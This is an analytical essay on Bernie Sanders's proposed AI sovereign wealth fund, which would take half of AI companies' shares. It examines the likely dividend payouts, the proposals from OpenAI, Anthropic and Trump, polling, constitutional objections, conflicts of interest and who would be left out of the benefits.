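Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current share prices. The bill would let Congress spend 5% of its value each year, which is $350 billion, or just over $1,000 per American. The headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) overstates the payment by a factor of twelve because it gives the yearly amount as a monthly one. Congress would still have to vote for the payments, and spending the whole sum on them would leave nothing for the health care, education and housing that the bill also mentions.

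Finding the cash would be harder. The bill forbids payments that would require the fund to sell shares, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders expects to rely on company dividends. Private shareholders would own the other half and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to get $350 billion. That is more than twice what Nvidia would earn before tax in a year at its latest pace. A developer worth $1 trillion would have to pay out $50 billion a year, which is nearly three quarters of Anthropic's current yearly revenue.

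The government could vote its shares and collect dividends at the same time, so the blogger Cameron (2026) goes too far in arguing, in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, that it would have to choose between using the shares to control the companies and selling them to pay the public. But the promised 5% is far more than technology companies usually pay, and forcing them to pay it would leave them less to invest. A more modest plan would pass on whatever dividends the companies paid, which might be very little for years.

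Sanders's office also says that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses and the government would not. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, so it would have no purchase money to lose. But the fund would bear half of any fall in value, and people who had come to rely on $1,000 a year would notice a drop to $500.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Trump have proposed

AI companies support sharing the gains in principle, though on much easier terms. In a 2026 policy document, OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already suggested in 2021 that large companies contribute shares worth 2.5% of their value every year (Diamant, 2026, *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows*). At that rate, a company would hand over more than a fifth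 of its shares in ten years and half in about 27.

OpenAI's latest reported offer is smaller. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described early talks in July about giving the government a single 5% stake. At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, that would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $180 for each American. OpenAI wanted other developers to give similar stakes, but Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic showed no sign of joining. Cameron cites a later report that Altman had privately denied the plan. No agreement appears to have followed.

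Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a June 2026 essay that growth from AI "should create the tax base for shared prosperity". Roll Call quotes the essay as suggesting that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, taxes on the relevant companies or higher capital gains taxes could finance a basic income. Amodei also mentioned universal capital accounts, which would give people assets of their own. The essay advises governments and does not commit Anthropic to anything.

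President Donald Trump has been more open to public ownership than his party's history would suggest. In June he said that "pieces could be given to the American public", and NOTUS's *Trump Is Talking With Tech Executives* reports that he was considering dividend payments. His government already owns stakes in several companies, including the chipmaker Intel. He ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund in February 2025, but Columbia Gorge News found that none existed by June 2026. According to Cameron, Trump told *TIME* in October only that he "might" take a stake in AI companies.

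Sanders's bill has made no progress either. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists a single sponsor and no action since the Senate sent the bill to its finance committee on the day he introduced it. Unless both houses pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

The public is much keener on the share transfer than Congress is. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 69% of the 1,690 American adults surveyed by the research firm Verasight in June supported it. Diamant describes the proposal put to them as "requiring AI firms to transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund". Support fell only to 64% when the question named Sanders as a backer. That is strong support for such a radical measure, but agreeing with one sentence did not commit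 respondents to anything. Support might be lower among people who had heard that their own pension funds hold some of the shares, or that the first dividends could be tiny.

### A tax, a transfer of shares or a promise

Although Sanders's bill calls its levy a tax, it would work very differently from a yearly tax on profits.

| | Yearly tax on profits | Shares handed over now | Promise to pay later |
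|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | A legislature | A legislature, or the company if it gives them freely | The company |
| What a company can evade | Profits it can move abroad or offset with costs | Dividends, and growth it can move to a new company | Profits, and perhaps the contract itself |
| Who can undo it | Any later legislature | Whoever controls the shares, or a later legislature | The company and the distributor together |
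| Who benefits | Mainly residents of the taxing country | Whoever the shares are held for | Anyone the contract names |

The developer with the best prospects has the most reason not to sign a promise, and a law solves this problem because it doesn't need the developer's consent. But a law needs a majority in Congress, while a promise needs only the consent of a company's board. This gives the promise an advantage while the leading bill has one sponsor, though no developer appears to have made use of it yet.

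Shares are harder to evade than a charge on profits because the state can count them. In a Senate speech published by GovInfo, Sanders said he would tax the stock because it is far more valuable than the profits. A developer worth $1 trillion that makes no profit would owe nothing under a profit tax or a Windfall Clause, but under his tax it would give the fund shares worth $500 billion. If it later earned $2.4 trillion in a year, it would owe $250.8 billion under the clause and $504 billion in federal tax at 21%. Half of its shares would carry a claim on $948 billion, half of what remained after the federal tax, but the fund would receive only what the directors paid out.

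The bill uses some of the methods that make student loans easy to collect. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, businesses that bought at least $25 million of AI services or equipment would have to tell the tax authority whom they had paid, much as employers report wages. Splitting a company would do little to avoid the claim, because the bill adds up the receipts of companies under common control and takes the same half from each. A developer with $68 billion in receipts would need to become 340 unrelated companies to fall below the receipts threshold.

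The threshold creates a different problem. A start-up worth $10 billion with receipts of $199 million would owe nothing, but another $2 million in sales would cost its shareholders half of their company. The Australian borrowers who stayed just below their repayment threshold were avoiding a bill of about A$1,400, and a founder who stood to lose billions would surely hold back sales or sell the business first. A percentage that rose gradually with receipts would remove most of this incentive.

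None of the three arrangements is safe from later changes. In 2017 Congress cut the federal tax rate on corporate profits from 35% to 21%. A cut of that size would save a company with profits of $2.4 trillion $336 billion a year, so the company could afford to spend a great deal on lobbying for it. Sanders complains in Roll Call that AI companies can already spend heavily against their opponents in elections. A later Congress could also sell the fund's shares back to the companies cheaply. Shares have some advantage because voters could see the fund's value and the sale price, whereas few people would follow a change in the rules on deductible costs.

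### Objections to public ownership

WinBuzzer's *Bernie Sanders Proposes $7 Trillion AI Wealth Fund Bill* (2026) reports that critics from the start-up sector see the plan as hostile. Their legal case would probably rest on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation. If a court required compensation, the public would have to pay roughly the full value of the shares, $7 trillion.

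The bill addresses this by calling the transfer an excise tax, since governments don't compensate people for taxing them. A court might disregard that label, as regulators did with ISAs. It might also decide that the transfer is a tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. That requirement would make the levy unworkable. The outcome is hard to predict because the Supreme Court avoided deciding in *Moore v. United States* (2024) whether Congress may tax gains that owners have not yet realised. An ordinary tax on profits or a voluntary gift of 5% carries almost none of this risk.

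Sanders's moral reply is that developers trained their models on the work of millions of people without paying them. This is a good argument for sharing the profits, but it doesn't justify setting the share at half, or taking as much from a company that makes robots or runs data centres as from one that trains models. In addition, many of the writers and artists whose work they used aren't American.

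Another worry is that a government with shares in a company will regulate it gently. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would have a financial interest when it decided whether to restrict an OpenAI model. Even a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion (Axios, *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*, 2026). With a $7 trillion fund, a safety rule that lowered AI share prices by 10% would cost the public $700 billion on paper and reduce yearly payments by about $100 per person. Zuckerman suspects that a fund would mainly protect AI companies from regulation and competition (*Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, 2026).

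A government that taxes profits at 21% already gains when companies do well, so owning shares would add to an existing conflict of interest. The bill tries to limit this conflict by letting the fund's directors put public safety and workers' welfare above profit. It also bars the commission from using the fund to rescue a failing AI company. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would still have reasons never to let the companies fail. Congress could pay for a rescue with other money. The commissioners' independence is also uncertain. The bill lets the president dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, but in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down similar protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. That agency had a single director, so the ruling may not apply to a commission.

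Norway avoids much of this conflict by putting its oil revenue into a fund that owns small stakes in thousands of companies around the world. The fund is worth more than $2 trillion, or over $390,000 per citizen. An American fund could gradually swap its AI shares for a similar mix of investments. Regulators would then have less reason to protect AI companies, but the public would give up most of its claim on an AI windfall.

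AI companies, unlike oil fields, can move abroad. The bill would treat a company that moved as American if its old shareholders still owned more than half of it, or if its managers stayed in the US and it kept at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income there. It makes an exception for companies with substantial business in their new country. These rules should stop moves that exist only on paper, but they would do little to stop founders from starting the next company in London or Singapore, or investors from financing it there. A truly one-time levy would do less harm, because it would fall on money that investors had already spent. But the bill takes half of every later share issue, so investors would have to consider it when deciding where to put their money.

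### Who is left out

All these public plans would pay Americans. The $350 billion would come to about $43 per person if it were spread over the whole world, but the bill would give nothing to people outside the US. The transfer would also take money from the OpenAI Foundation, which is meant to serve everyone. Doubling the number of OpenAI's shares would halve the value of the foundation's stake, from roughly $270 billion to $135 billion.

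Other countries could tax the profits that AI companies earn from customers in those countries, though poor countries have few of them. The US could also share its fund. It has usually spent around 1% of its federal budget on foreign aid, and 1% of $350 billion would give each person abroad about 45 cents a year.

O'Keefe and colleagues prefer a promise for this purpose because a contract can send money to any country. They add that the best charities tend to do more good per dollar than governments do with tax revenue. A company can also sign a contract before any government is ready to act, which matters if a windfall arrives before a law is passed.

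Those advantages depend on the company signing and then paying. A tax is clearly better for supporting workers who lose their jobs in the companies' home country, since it also reaches developers that refuse to sign and companies whose profits are too small for the Windfall Clause. But if an American tax replaced the payments entirely, as O'Keefe and colleagues would tentatively allow, people abroad, who have the weakest claim on any AI company, would lose the one arrangement designed to include them. A signatory could avoid this by promising them a fixed share of its windfall, whatever it paid in tax at home.
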